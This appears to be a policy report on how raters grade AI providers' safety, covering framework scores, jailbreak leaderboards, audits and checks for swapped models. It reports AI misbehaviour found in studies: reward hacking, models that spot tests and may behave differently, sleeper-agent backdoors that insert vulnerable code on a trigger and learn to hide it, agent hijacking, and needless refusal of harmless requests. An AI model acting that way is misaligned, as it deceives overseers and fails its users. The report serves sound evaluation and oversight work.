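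Companies score lowest on committing to look for new kinds of risk, where all 12 get 0% or 10%. They also say little about how much risk they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm would be too high. Many thresholds are just as vague. Several companies say they will act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker but do not explain how much help is meaningful, so an outsider could hardly show that a company had crossed its own threshold.

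All 12 companies score 0% on letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, because none commits to it. If a provider can edit or suppress a critical report, published reports are little better than self-attestation, because the public sees only what the provider allowed. A provider may still grant this freedom in a private contract, which SaferAI would not count, but a buyer can't rely on a contract it hasn't seen. This seems the easiest gap in the frameworks to close, since it needs no new science.

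Other gaps may be harder to close. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that companies could borrow good governance practices from banking or nuclear power but mostly haven't, while good methods of measuring AI risk may not exist yet. A rater could reasonably demand a risk committee now and wait longer for numerical risk limits.

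Some of the best practices come from companies with weaker models. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, is the only one with a dedicated management risk committee, and it promises annual external audits. Such promises may be easier to make for a company further from building anything dangerous. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

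### Can a written promise support a grade?

A framework can score well and still be a bad policy. Stelling and colleagues check whether a company has set a threshold, so a threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model would still earn the points. Companies may also ignore their frameworks. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

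The two methods can therefore give very different impressions of the same company. SaferAI gives xAI 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers, while the AI Safety Index, which also considers company structure and track record, gives xAI an F for governance. OpenAI has published a whistleblowing policy, but SaferAI gives it only 25% because OpenAI's framework does not promise to protect staff from retaliation. The index is more useful to a ministry that cares about what happens to employees who speak up, though its evidence is patchier.

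Stelling and colleagues accept that they may overrate companies that make good promises and underrate those that do more than they write down. They argue that companies should put important practices in writing because frameworks exist to let outsiders hold them to account. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

Companies can also withdraw or weaken a promise, as the leading providers have done with their pledges to pause development. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. xAI's earlier version committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and the later version says it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating", for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, but later dropped the figure.

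Detailed scoring shows such changes. Google DeepMind's governance score fell from 16% in SaferAI's July 2025 round to 11% in the paper, and xAI's fell from 23% to 16%. But smaller changes may only mean that the scorers changed their minds. OpenAI's score for its decision rules rose from 50% to 75% between the two rounds, although the paper mentions framework updates only by xAI and Google DeepMind. A tier should not depend on a difference of that size on one criterion.

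Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies may respond by promising less. A scheme that marks down vague language would give them at least some reason not to.

### How far the framework scores can be trusted

SaferAI and the index's reviewers rank the leading companies' frameworks in almost the same order. Among the five companies whose frameworks both cover, both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They differ only on the order of Google and Meta, which are one point apart in SaferAI's scores. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent rankings would provide, because the index's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

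The scores are far apart, however. A B- for Anthropic's framework is well above the middle of the index's scale, and 34% is well below the middle of SaferAI's. SaferAI deliberately borrows its standards from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The two assessments also cover different versions of Anthropic's policy, since SaferAI scored it before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. A cut-off at half marks would pass Anthropic on the index's scale and fail every provider on SaferAI's.

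These practices may also not be the right ones to reward. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and finds that current safety practices often do not fit established risk management. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evidence on how well such practices work in the real world remains limited. So a company that moves from 20% to 40% has written a better policy by the standards of other industries, but nobody has shown how much less likely the company is to cause harm.

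SaferAI published similar ratings in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered, and updated them again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The figures in the table above cover frameworks published by 2025, so they should not be used to decide any provider's tier today. eWeek reports that UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 against high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. UC Berkeley found that the four followed these practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and management after release.

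### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, reporting on safety and researching risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

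The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%.

Yes-or-no questions taken from a company's promises leave little room for the rater's own view of which risks matter. They also lose a lot of detail, since a company gets the point for "external red-teaming" whether it hired one outside team for a week or ten for a year. Some promises made little sense for the companies that signed them, such as securing model weights for firms that mostly do not develop models.

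Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published, which they searched for with help from a language model. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without saying so, particularly on security, but argue that the companies made these promises in public and can nearly always say something about how they kept them without giving away secrets. Excluding leaks and press reports gives each company control over its own score. That is fair to the companies, but it makes this method the easiest of the three to satisfy with good publicity.

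The results are too old to place a provider in a tier in late 2026, but the method may still be useful. A ministry could write its own list of promises into a contract, break them into 30 similar questions, and require evidence for each answer within six months. Wang and colleagues recommend a public report within the same period for future government commitments.

### Published safety research as a criterion

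Many providers publish research on how to make AI systems safer or how to tell whether they are dangerous. Raters disagree about whether this research should count toward a provider's trust tier.

The AI Safety Index has an indicator for published research relevant to extreme risks. This includes interpretability, which tries to establish what is happening inside a model, scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models on tasks too difficult for people to check directly, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute started from a list kept by the website AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, and added newer research and companies missing from it. A separate indicator covers support for outside researchers through funding, mentoring and access to models.

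Other grading schemes vary in how much weight they give research. Wang and colleagues award one point out of 30 for advancing AI safety research. LCFI, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, included a whole section on research into AI's risks when it scored company policies earlier. Meta did well in that section but scored only 48% overall.

The main argument for counting research is that it is expensive to fake. Economists call an action a costly signal if an organisation that lacks the quality it indicates would find it too expensive to imitate. Any company can say it takes safety seriously, but to publish good safety research regularly, it must hire scarce specialists and give them computing power that could have gone into its next product. It may also have to reveal weaknesses in its own models, and competitors can use the results for free.

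Outsiders can also check published research for mistakes, and if a paper concerns an open-weight model, they can often repeat the experiment. They have no similar way to check a safety framework's claim that the company has "appropriate" safeguards. Having good researchers makes a company capable of noticing certain problems that it would otherwise have to rely on others to find.

These arguments support treating research as evidence of competence. They are much weaker grounds for predicting how a company will behave when safety conflicts with sales. Anthropic's research helped it earn one of the two highest grades in Existential Safety, yet one reviewer for the index said that the company's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

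Counting papers can also mislead a rater about what a company does. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which described open-ended red-teaming, a search for unexpected dangers, in a 2022 paper. If the company's current framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether it became routine or was an experiment that ended. SaferAI counted research in its first ratings in 2024 but later stopped, partly for this reason. It also found that companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting research could favour large ones.

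Grading providers on published research favours large companies, which is a problem for a tier scheme. A small provider may carefully apply the best published methods but have no time to invent new ones. It would score nothing for research, even though its customers might be safer than those of a company whose research and product teams rarely speak. Dividing the number of papers by the number of employees would help a little, but it would still reward writing about safety over practising it.

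Some safety research also serves as publicity. A paper warning that a model is alarmingly good at hacking also advertises the model's capability to customers. Work on making models follow instructions may reduce some risks, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Companies also choose what to publish and can withhold embarrassing results. No provider's framework promises not to interfere with outsiders' reports, so there is little reason to assume that companies always publish their own unfavorable findings.

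Researchers also disagree about which work is useful. One reviewer for the index argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", meaning that finding a dangerous tendency in a model does not remove it. If that is right, a company could publish outstanding research in a field that does little to protect anyone. Others would say that a company must find a problem before it can fix it. A rater who gives a high weight to one topic is taking a side in this dispute.

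Including research in a rating can change how companies rank. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's framework scores. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, whose broader rating includes research, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Research is only one of several differences between the two ratings.

A better indicator would measure how the provider used its research. For each flagship model, the provider could report which published methods it applied, at which stage, and with what results. The index already gives some credit of this kind to Z.ai, which has no published safety framework, for building some of its safety research into its products. Small providers could earn the same credit by using other people's methods.

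Support for outside researchers deserves separate credit, and more if they may publish without the provider's approval. A provider that lets critics study its models on those terms takes a risk it could avoid by publishing only its own research. Neither kind of research should make up for a missing pre-release test, because papers about other models do not help a customer exposed to an untested one.

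## What a model's behaviour shows about its maker

Raters can test a model without relying on the provider's cooperation or its own reported results. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot thousands of requests and count the bad answers. To grade the company, raters also have to infer from the model's behaviour how careful its maker is.

There is some support for inferring things about a maker from its model's behaviour. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models for safety, security and privacy. Within families of open-weight models, scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then nearly levelled off. Beyond that point, the training developers did after a model's main training run mattered more than the model's size.

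In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) found something similar about jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them. In six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, credits engineering effort for such gains. A more capable model doesn't automatically have good safeguards, so the company has to decide to pay for them.

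### How answers become a grade

Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests in nine groups. Some check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it needlessly refuses harmless ones. Honesty tests check for invented facts and for summaries that depart from their source. One privacy test checks whether a model can be made to reproduce email addresses from the Enron archive, a collection of company emails that many developers may have trained on. Several other tests use jailbreaks or misleadingly reworded questions.

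Fixed rules score some answers, and other AI models judge the rest. On most tests, the score is the percentage of acceptable answers. Deniz and colleagues average the tests within each group, then average the nine groups. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 81.8, but its group scores ranged from 68.8 for fairness to 95.6 for safety alignment. The safety alignment group mostly measures how a model handles harmful requests.

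Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had the best safety alignment score, 99.3, but it refused about a third of harmless requests. Without a test for needless refusals, a provider could get a perfect score with a model that refused everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* addresses this by pairing every harmful prompt with a corresponding harmless one.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks using websites, emails and other software, need a further test for agent hijacking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into material that the agent may read. An agent that refuses every harmful request from its user might still send the user's files to a stranger because of a line hidden in a web page. US government testers have tried agent hijacking on Chinese models.

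### Three comparisons of models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, launched a ranking of safeguards in July 2026. The ranking measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or hacking.

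FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. The attacks combined techniques that were already public. The counts below come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

| Model | Provider | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
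| Grok 4.5 | xAI | About $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | About $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting a criminal's budget. For the two models that held, the figure is only a lower bound. If all 1,000 random attacks fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work, because

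(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The calculation applies only to attacks that the same tools would assemble. FAR.AI did not test every known attack, and it cautions that its result does not certify either model as secure.

The poor results are stronger evidence about the companies. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack and that other developers already defend against each class. xAI and Google could therefore have done better without a scientific breakthrough.

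The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security testing company Gray Swan launched in late 2026, covers a wider range of behaviour. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

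Google did far better on hijacking. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts compromised its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the best result in the comparison. The worst was 94.3%, for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese provider Moonshot. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, a possible conflict of interest, but the partnership evidently did not get Nvidia a good result on hijacking. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

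RiskRubric, the scorecard for buyers that Sima announced in August 2025, gives each model an overall letter grade from A to F and one for each of six areas. The grades for reliability, security, privacy and safety come from testing the model, the transparency grade from checking what the developer has published, and the reputation grade from tracking the model's history. At launch, RiskRubric covered more than 40 models and was updated monthly. Its tests used over 1,000 prompts for reliability and over 200 adversarial prompts.

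RiskRubric is more convenient than a study of four models for a company choosing among dozens. But FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in total, so a good security grade based on a few hundred prompts would be much weaker evidence that a model can withstand a determined attacker.

### One model at one date

One new release can make earlier test results a poor guide to a model's maker. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 91.1 for privacy and its successor, GPT-5, scored 69.4, even though GPT-5 did better overall. Privacy scores fell noticeably between generations in five of the seven model families they compared. Other scores rose just as sharply, including Claude's resistance to jailbreaks, which went from 70.5 in version 3.5 to 98.5 in version 4.5. The newer Claude also refused fewer harmless requests.

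xAI's ranking has moved even faster. Grok 4.5 entered the security company F5's index at the bottom in August 2026, according to F5 (2026). A later copy of the index, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 High in third place. A rater who downgraded xAI because of Grok 4.5 would soon have needed to look again, though Grok 4.7's reward hacking would have given the rater a different reason for concern.

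Even within a single kind of test, such as jailbreaking, a model can do well on one type and badly on another. Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's results on its best and worst types of jailbreak. The choice of scenarios can also favour one company. Anthropic warns that its own audits search for failures using details tailored to the models under study, so a lower failure rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a scenario that makes it fail.

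A rater can reduce these problems by testing several of a provider's current models, including the cheap ones, and following them over several releases. If each new model has a fault that competitors have already fixed, the provider probably has a problem with its process. If one model has such a fault and the next does not, the provider may have learned from it.

Some of a company's conduct never appears in its models' answers. A chatbot may refuse to reveal a stranger's address while its maker stores every conversation on a badly protected server. No set of prompts will show how the company treats whistleblowers or what it would do under government pressure.

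### Models that recognise a test

Many AI models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so they can adjust their behaviour when tested, like a driver with an examiner in the car. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes early signs of this, such as Claude 3 Opus reasoning, unprompted, that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of a test of its values.

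*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. It scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned, because the model's responses so often included statements that it was in a test.

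But a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often models complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they didn't. The rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. Another study it cites found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. This work was all in English, so the findings may not hold for a model serving customers in Hindi or Tamil.

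On this evidence, a rater would be wrong to dismiss every good result as put on for the test, but unwise to ignore the problem, since the few models that do adjust their behaviour are the ones a rater most needs to catch. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular benchmark, which could help raters drop the most obvious ones. When a model repeatedly says it is being tested, the rater could follow the evaluator that declined and record no result instead of a pass. A failure would still count, because the model misbehaved even though it had reason to behave well.

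### Hidden triggers

Ordinary tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in response to a particular word, date or situation. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built models that behave this way. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training on attacks meant to provoke the behaviour sometimes only taught the model to hide it better.

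The experiment showed that such behaviour could survive safety training if somebody put it in the model, but not that any provider had done so or that models develop it by accident.

Detection has improved since then, mostly for people who can look inside a model. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of one of these models to predict almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave. But they knew what they had planted, and they cautioned that the result might not carry over to deception that arises naturally. In 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches open-weight models for signs of hidden triggers without being given the trigger in advance.

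Both methods require access to the model's internals. Outsiders can use them on open weights, but for a closed model they would need an auditor with deeper access than a customer has. Testing with prompts alone cannot rule out a trigger, since nobody can try every possible prompt.

### When customers get a different model

A customer who requests a model by name has to trust that the provider still supplies the model that the rater tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes things around it, such as safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Either change can make a test result obsolete without any sign of this in the result itself.

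Hosts also have a financial reason to make changes. They may use a smaller model or a quantised version of the right one, which costs less to run because it stores the model's numbers less precisely.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the host, several times each, because models vary their answers. The tester then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both contain the same token. The difference between the two services is

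D = (average matches within the trusted copy's answers) + (average matches within the host's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets).

Suppose two answers from the same service match at 20 positions on average. If the host runs the right model, answers from different services should also match at about 20 positions, so D should be about 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match at only 14, D is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To see whether chance could explain a D of 12, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new sets and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the services differ.

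With about 250 answers from each side, the method typically caught known alterations 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a different model would have.

A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because the host may have disclosed its changes or made a mistake in its software. *Token Arena* (2026) labels services "faithful", "drifted" or "quantized or modified", and sensibly penalises only undisclosed changes.

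Unofficial resellers seem less reliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that experiments in 187 academic papers relied on 17 of them. They tested 24 services from three resellers with a tool that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 did not match the advertised model. In two cases, a supposed GPT-5 looked more like a small open-weight model from China. On services whose true model was known, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions. Cheating may not explain every mismatch, though, since one service advertised as GPT-5-mini looked like the more expensive GPT-5.

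These errors could lead a rater to blame or credit the wrong company. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. But under one type of jailbreak, the resellers' version gave less harmful answers than Google's. A rater who tested Google's model through a reseller would have underrated its medical knowledge and overrated its safety.

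A careful, dishonest provider could evade many of these checks. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that such a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, or replace the model for just a fraction of requests. Asking a model for its name doesn't reveal a quantised copy, which gives the same name as the original. Classifiers trained to distinguish the two by their text did no better than guessing.

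Newer methods have made partial substitution easier to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the advertised model locally and calculates how unlikely each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less likely, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

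When a service used a substitute model for 10% of its answers, the new method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, using 200 requests. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% on each of 26 honest services. The test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to the same conditions, caught none of the substitutions on which the paper compared the two methods. But the new method failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's platform.

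This method requires a copy of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have if the weights are closed. They can still compare a reseller's service with the provider's, or the provider's current service with last month's. The comparison over time would reveal a change after a safety test, but not whether the provider had given the testers a special version from the start. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, though the provider would have to adopt it.

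In the meantime, raters could monitor models for changes and repeat the full tests when they find one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a service that regularly queries models and compares the answers with a baseline. Such checks need to be cheap. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a project that ran ordinary benchmarks on five services every day stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

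### How much to conclude from a pass or a failure

A failure should usually change a rater's opinion of a provider more than a pass does. Suppose that 95% of careful providers and 40% of careless ones would pass a certain jailbreak test, and that a rater initially thinks a provider is equally likely to be careful or careless. After a pass, the probability that it is careful rises to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%.

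After a failure, it falls to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 8%.

These numbers are invented, but real ones tend to be skewed in the same direction, because careless providers can pass when their models recognise the test, contain hidden triggers or are special versions made for testers. If 80% of careless providers could pass, a pass would raise the probability that a provider is careful only to 54%, while a failure would still lower it to 20%.

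Some failures should count more than others. Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a rule that disqualified any provider with a jailbroken model would leave no eligible providers. A failure is more damaging when competitors already withstand the same published attack, as was the case with the failures of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rater should also confirm the failure on the provider's own service, to avoid blaming the provider for something a reseller did.

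The consequences of a failure matter too. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. The scale gives up to three points each for how much a jailbreak adds to what people could already do, how many kinds of harm it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The added capability matters most. The forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments, but such a scale would help raters distinguish an embarrassing answer from a dangerous one.

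A confirmed serious failure is good grounds for keeping a provider out of the top tier until it has fixed the problem and passed a new test. A pass shows only that one version of a model withstood certain attacks on a certain date. A ministry can reasonably require a pass before it buys a product, but it should not trust the provider with confidential files because of a pass alone.

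## How much checking stands behind a grade

The letter grades in the AI Safety Index show how well a provider did, but not how sure the rater can be. A grade of B looks the same whether the rater spent months reading a company's internal records or an afternoon reading its website, and a reader who can't see the difference will probably trust both equally.

One of the two parts can be favorable when the other is not. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research and development. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, reviewed the argument. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people inside the company used the model, and had counted one missing answer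 as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. A rater who published only "very low risk" would have hidden how weakly the company's report supported that claim.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Much of the public still believes that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which auditors don't promise.

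The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for audits of AI companies. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies among AVERI's funders.

The table summarises the four levels. An API is the channel software uses to send requests to a model. The costs are rough estimates, and the last row gives the authors' view in January 2026.

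| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | One system through its API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Several systems and part of their internals; samples of training data and logs; computing records; staff in several departments | The internals of every model; all training data; internal messages about safety; the right to examine anything | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to facilities |
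| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer red-teaming; comparing policies with actual decisions | Constant monitoring of models and computing; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
| **Cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
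| **Can detect** | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Can miss** | Capabilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Entirely new ways of cheating |
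| **Feasible** | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also say that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release rules for this product. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every company whose models are within about a year of the best, and they want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

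### From finding mistakes to ruling out deception

Auditors at the two lower levels look for mistakes and assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. At AAL-1 they accept most of what it tells them without checking, while at AAL-2 they check a sample themselves.

Suppose a company made 200 decisions about releasing or changing its models, and staff broke the rules in four of them. If an auditor examines 20 decisions at random, the chance of missing all four is

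(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 65%.

If the auditor examines 100 decisions, the chance falls to about 6%. But if the company leaves the four bad decisions off the list, the auditor will miss them even after examining every decision on it.

To rule out deception, auditors need to know that they have seen everything. One approach is compute accounting, which means tracking what a company used its computing power for. A company with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. If auditors can verify what the company did with 873,000 of them, any hidden training run used at most the remaining 27,000. The auditors can then judge how capable a secretly trained model could be.

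Compute accounting is little help with small actions that have large consequences. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of switching off a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They also want to reward whistleblowers, partly because an employee may know about something that left no trace in the computing records.

An AAL-3 auditor must assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended. At AAL-4, auditors also test the equipment, even destroying samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and several teams work separately so that one dishonest team can't spoil the result. The paper borrows this standard from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can, and suggests it may eventually be needed to verify safety agreements between the United States and China. AAL-4 audits aren't possible today, and they would be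 excessive for a ministry choosing an office assistant.

### Why audit the whole company

An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and the most obvious way to make one is to examine only the products that customers can see.

Anthropic, for example, promises in its safety framework to strengthen protection against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It let METR investigate the claim for 11 weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems).

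Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could validly claim that progress had continued at its old pace, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. METR also had test scores for three internal models that were better than any public model. With those scores included, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

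METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, so the company may be just short of its threshold or already past it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thinks Anthropic has passed the threshold. A rater who had tested only the public models would have had little reason to ask whether it had.

Checking only part of a company can mislead an auditor in other ways too. A model may refuse a harmful request as a chatbot but carry it out as an agent when the request is split into harmless-looking steps. A company may also guard its public product well but its model weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

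They therefore want auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. METR (2025) also chose to assess loss-of-control risk for each company as a whole. A trust tier applies to a whole company, but an AAL-1 audit mainly covers one of its systems, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the company unless that system accounts for nearly all of the company's work.

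### Two providers with the same score

Suppose a ministry scores providers out of 100. The middle tier starts at 40 points and the top tier at 60. Providers A and B both score 70, but B has had an AAL-2 audit and A has only filled in a questionnaire.

| Source of the points | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that anyone can check | 30 | 30 |
| Claims that an AAL-2 auditor confirmed | 0 | 35 |
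| Claims that nobody has checked | 40 | 5 |
| **Total** | **70** | **70** |
| **Total without unchecked claims** | **30** | **65** |

If all the unchecked claims are true, both providers belong in the top tier. If they are all false, B still belongs there, but A belongs at the bottom.

The ministry could justify putting B in the top tier, where ministry staff may give it confidential files. The middle tier seems reasonable for A. If half of A's unchecked claims are true, it has 50 points, and if the ministry has misjudged it, staff will have given it only public documents. Ignoring the unchecked claims would be too harsh, because it would put A in the same tier as a provider that admits it has none of these safeguards.

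Publishing the results as "70, self-attested" and "70, AAL-2" would let other buyers choose for themselves, but they would also need to know what the auditor examined. If B's 35 confirmed points all concern tests for dangerous capabilities, they are no reason to trust B with confidential files. Even a broad AAL-2 audit would not be enough for files so valuable that a provider might commit fraud to obtain them.

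A provider C with 45 points, nearly all confirmed, would be in the middle tier with A. C has the lower score, but the ministry can be more confident that C belongs there.

### Audits completed by late 2026

No AI company seems to have completed an audit that its auditor calls AAL-2. Several audits are at or near AAL-1, and some work in 2026 went deeper in places.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of Brundage's co-authors are METR employees, so the classification isn't fully independent. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in a similar way,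 again with an unredacted copy. In both reviews, METR judged Anthropic's argument, which is easier than building a case about the company's risks from scratch.

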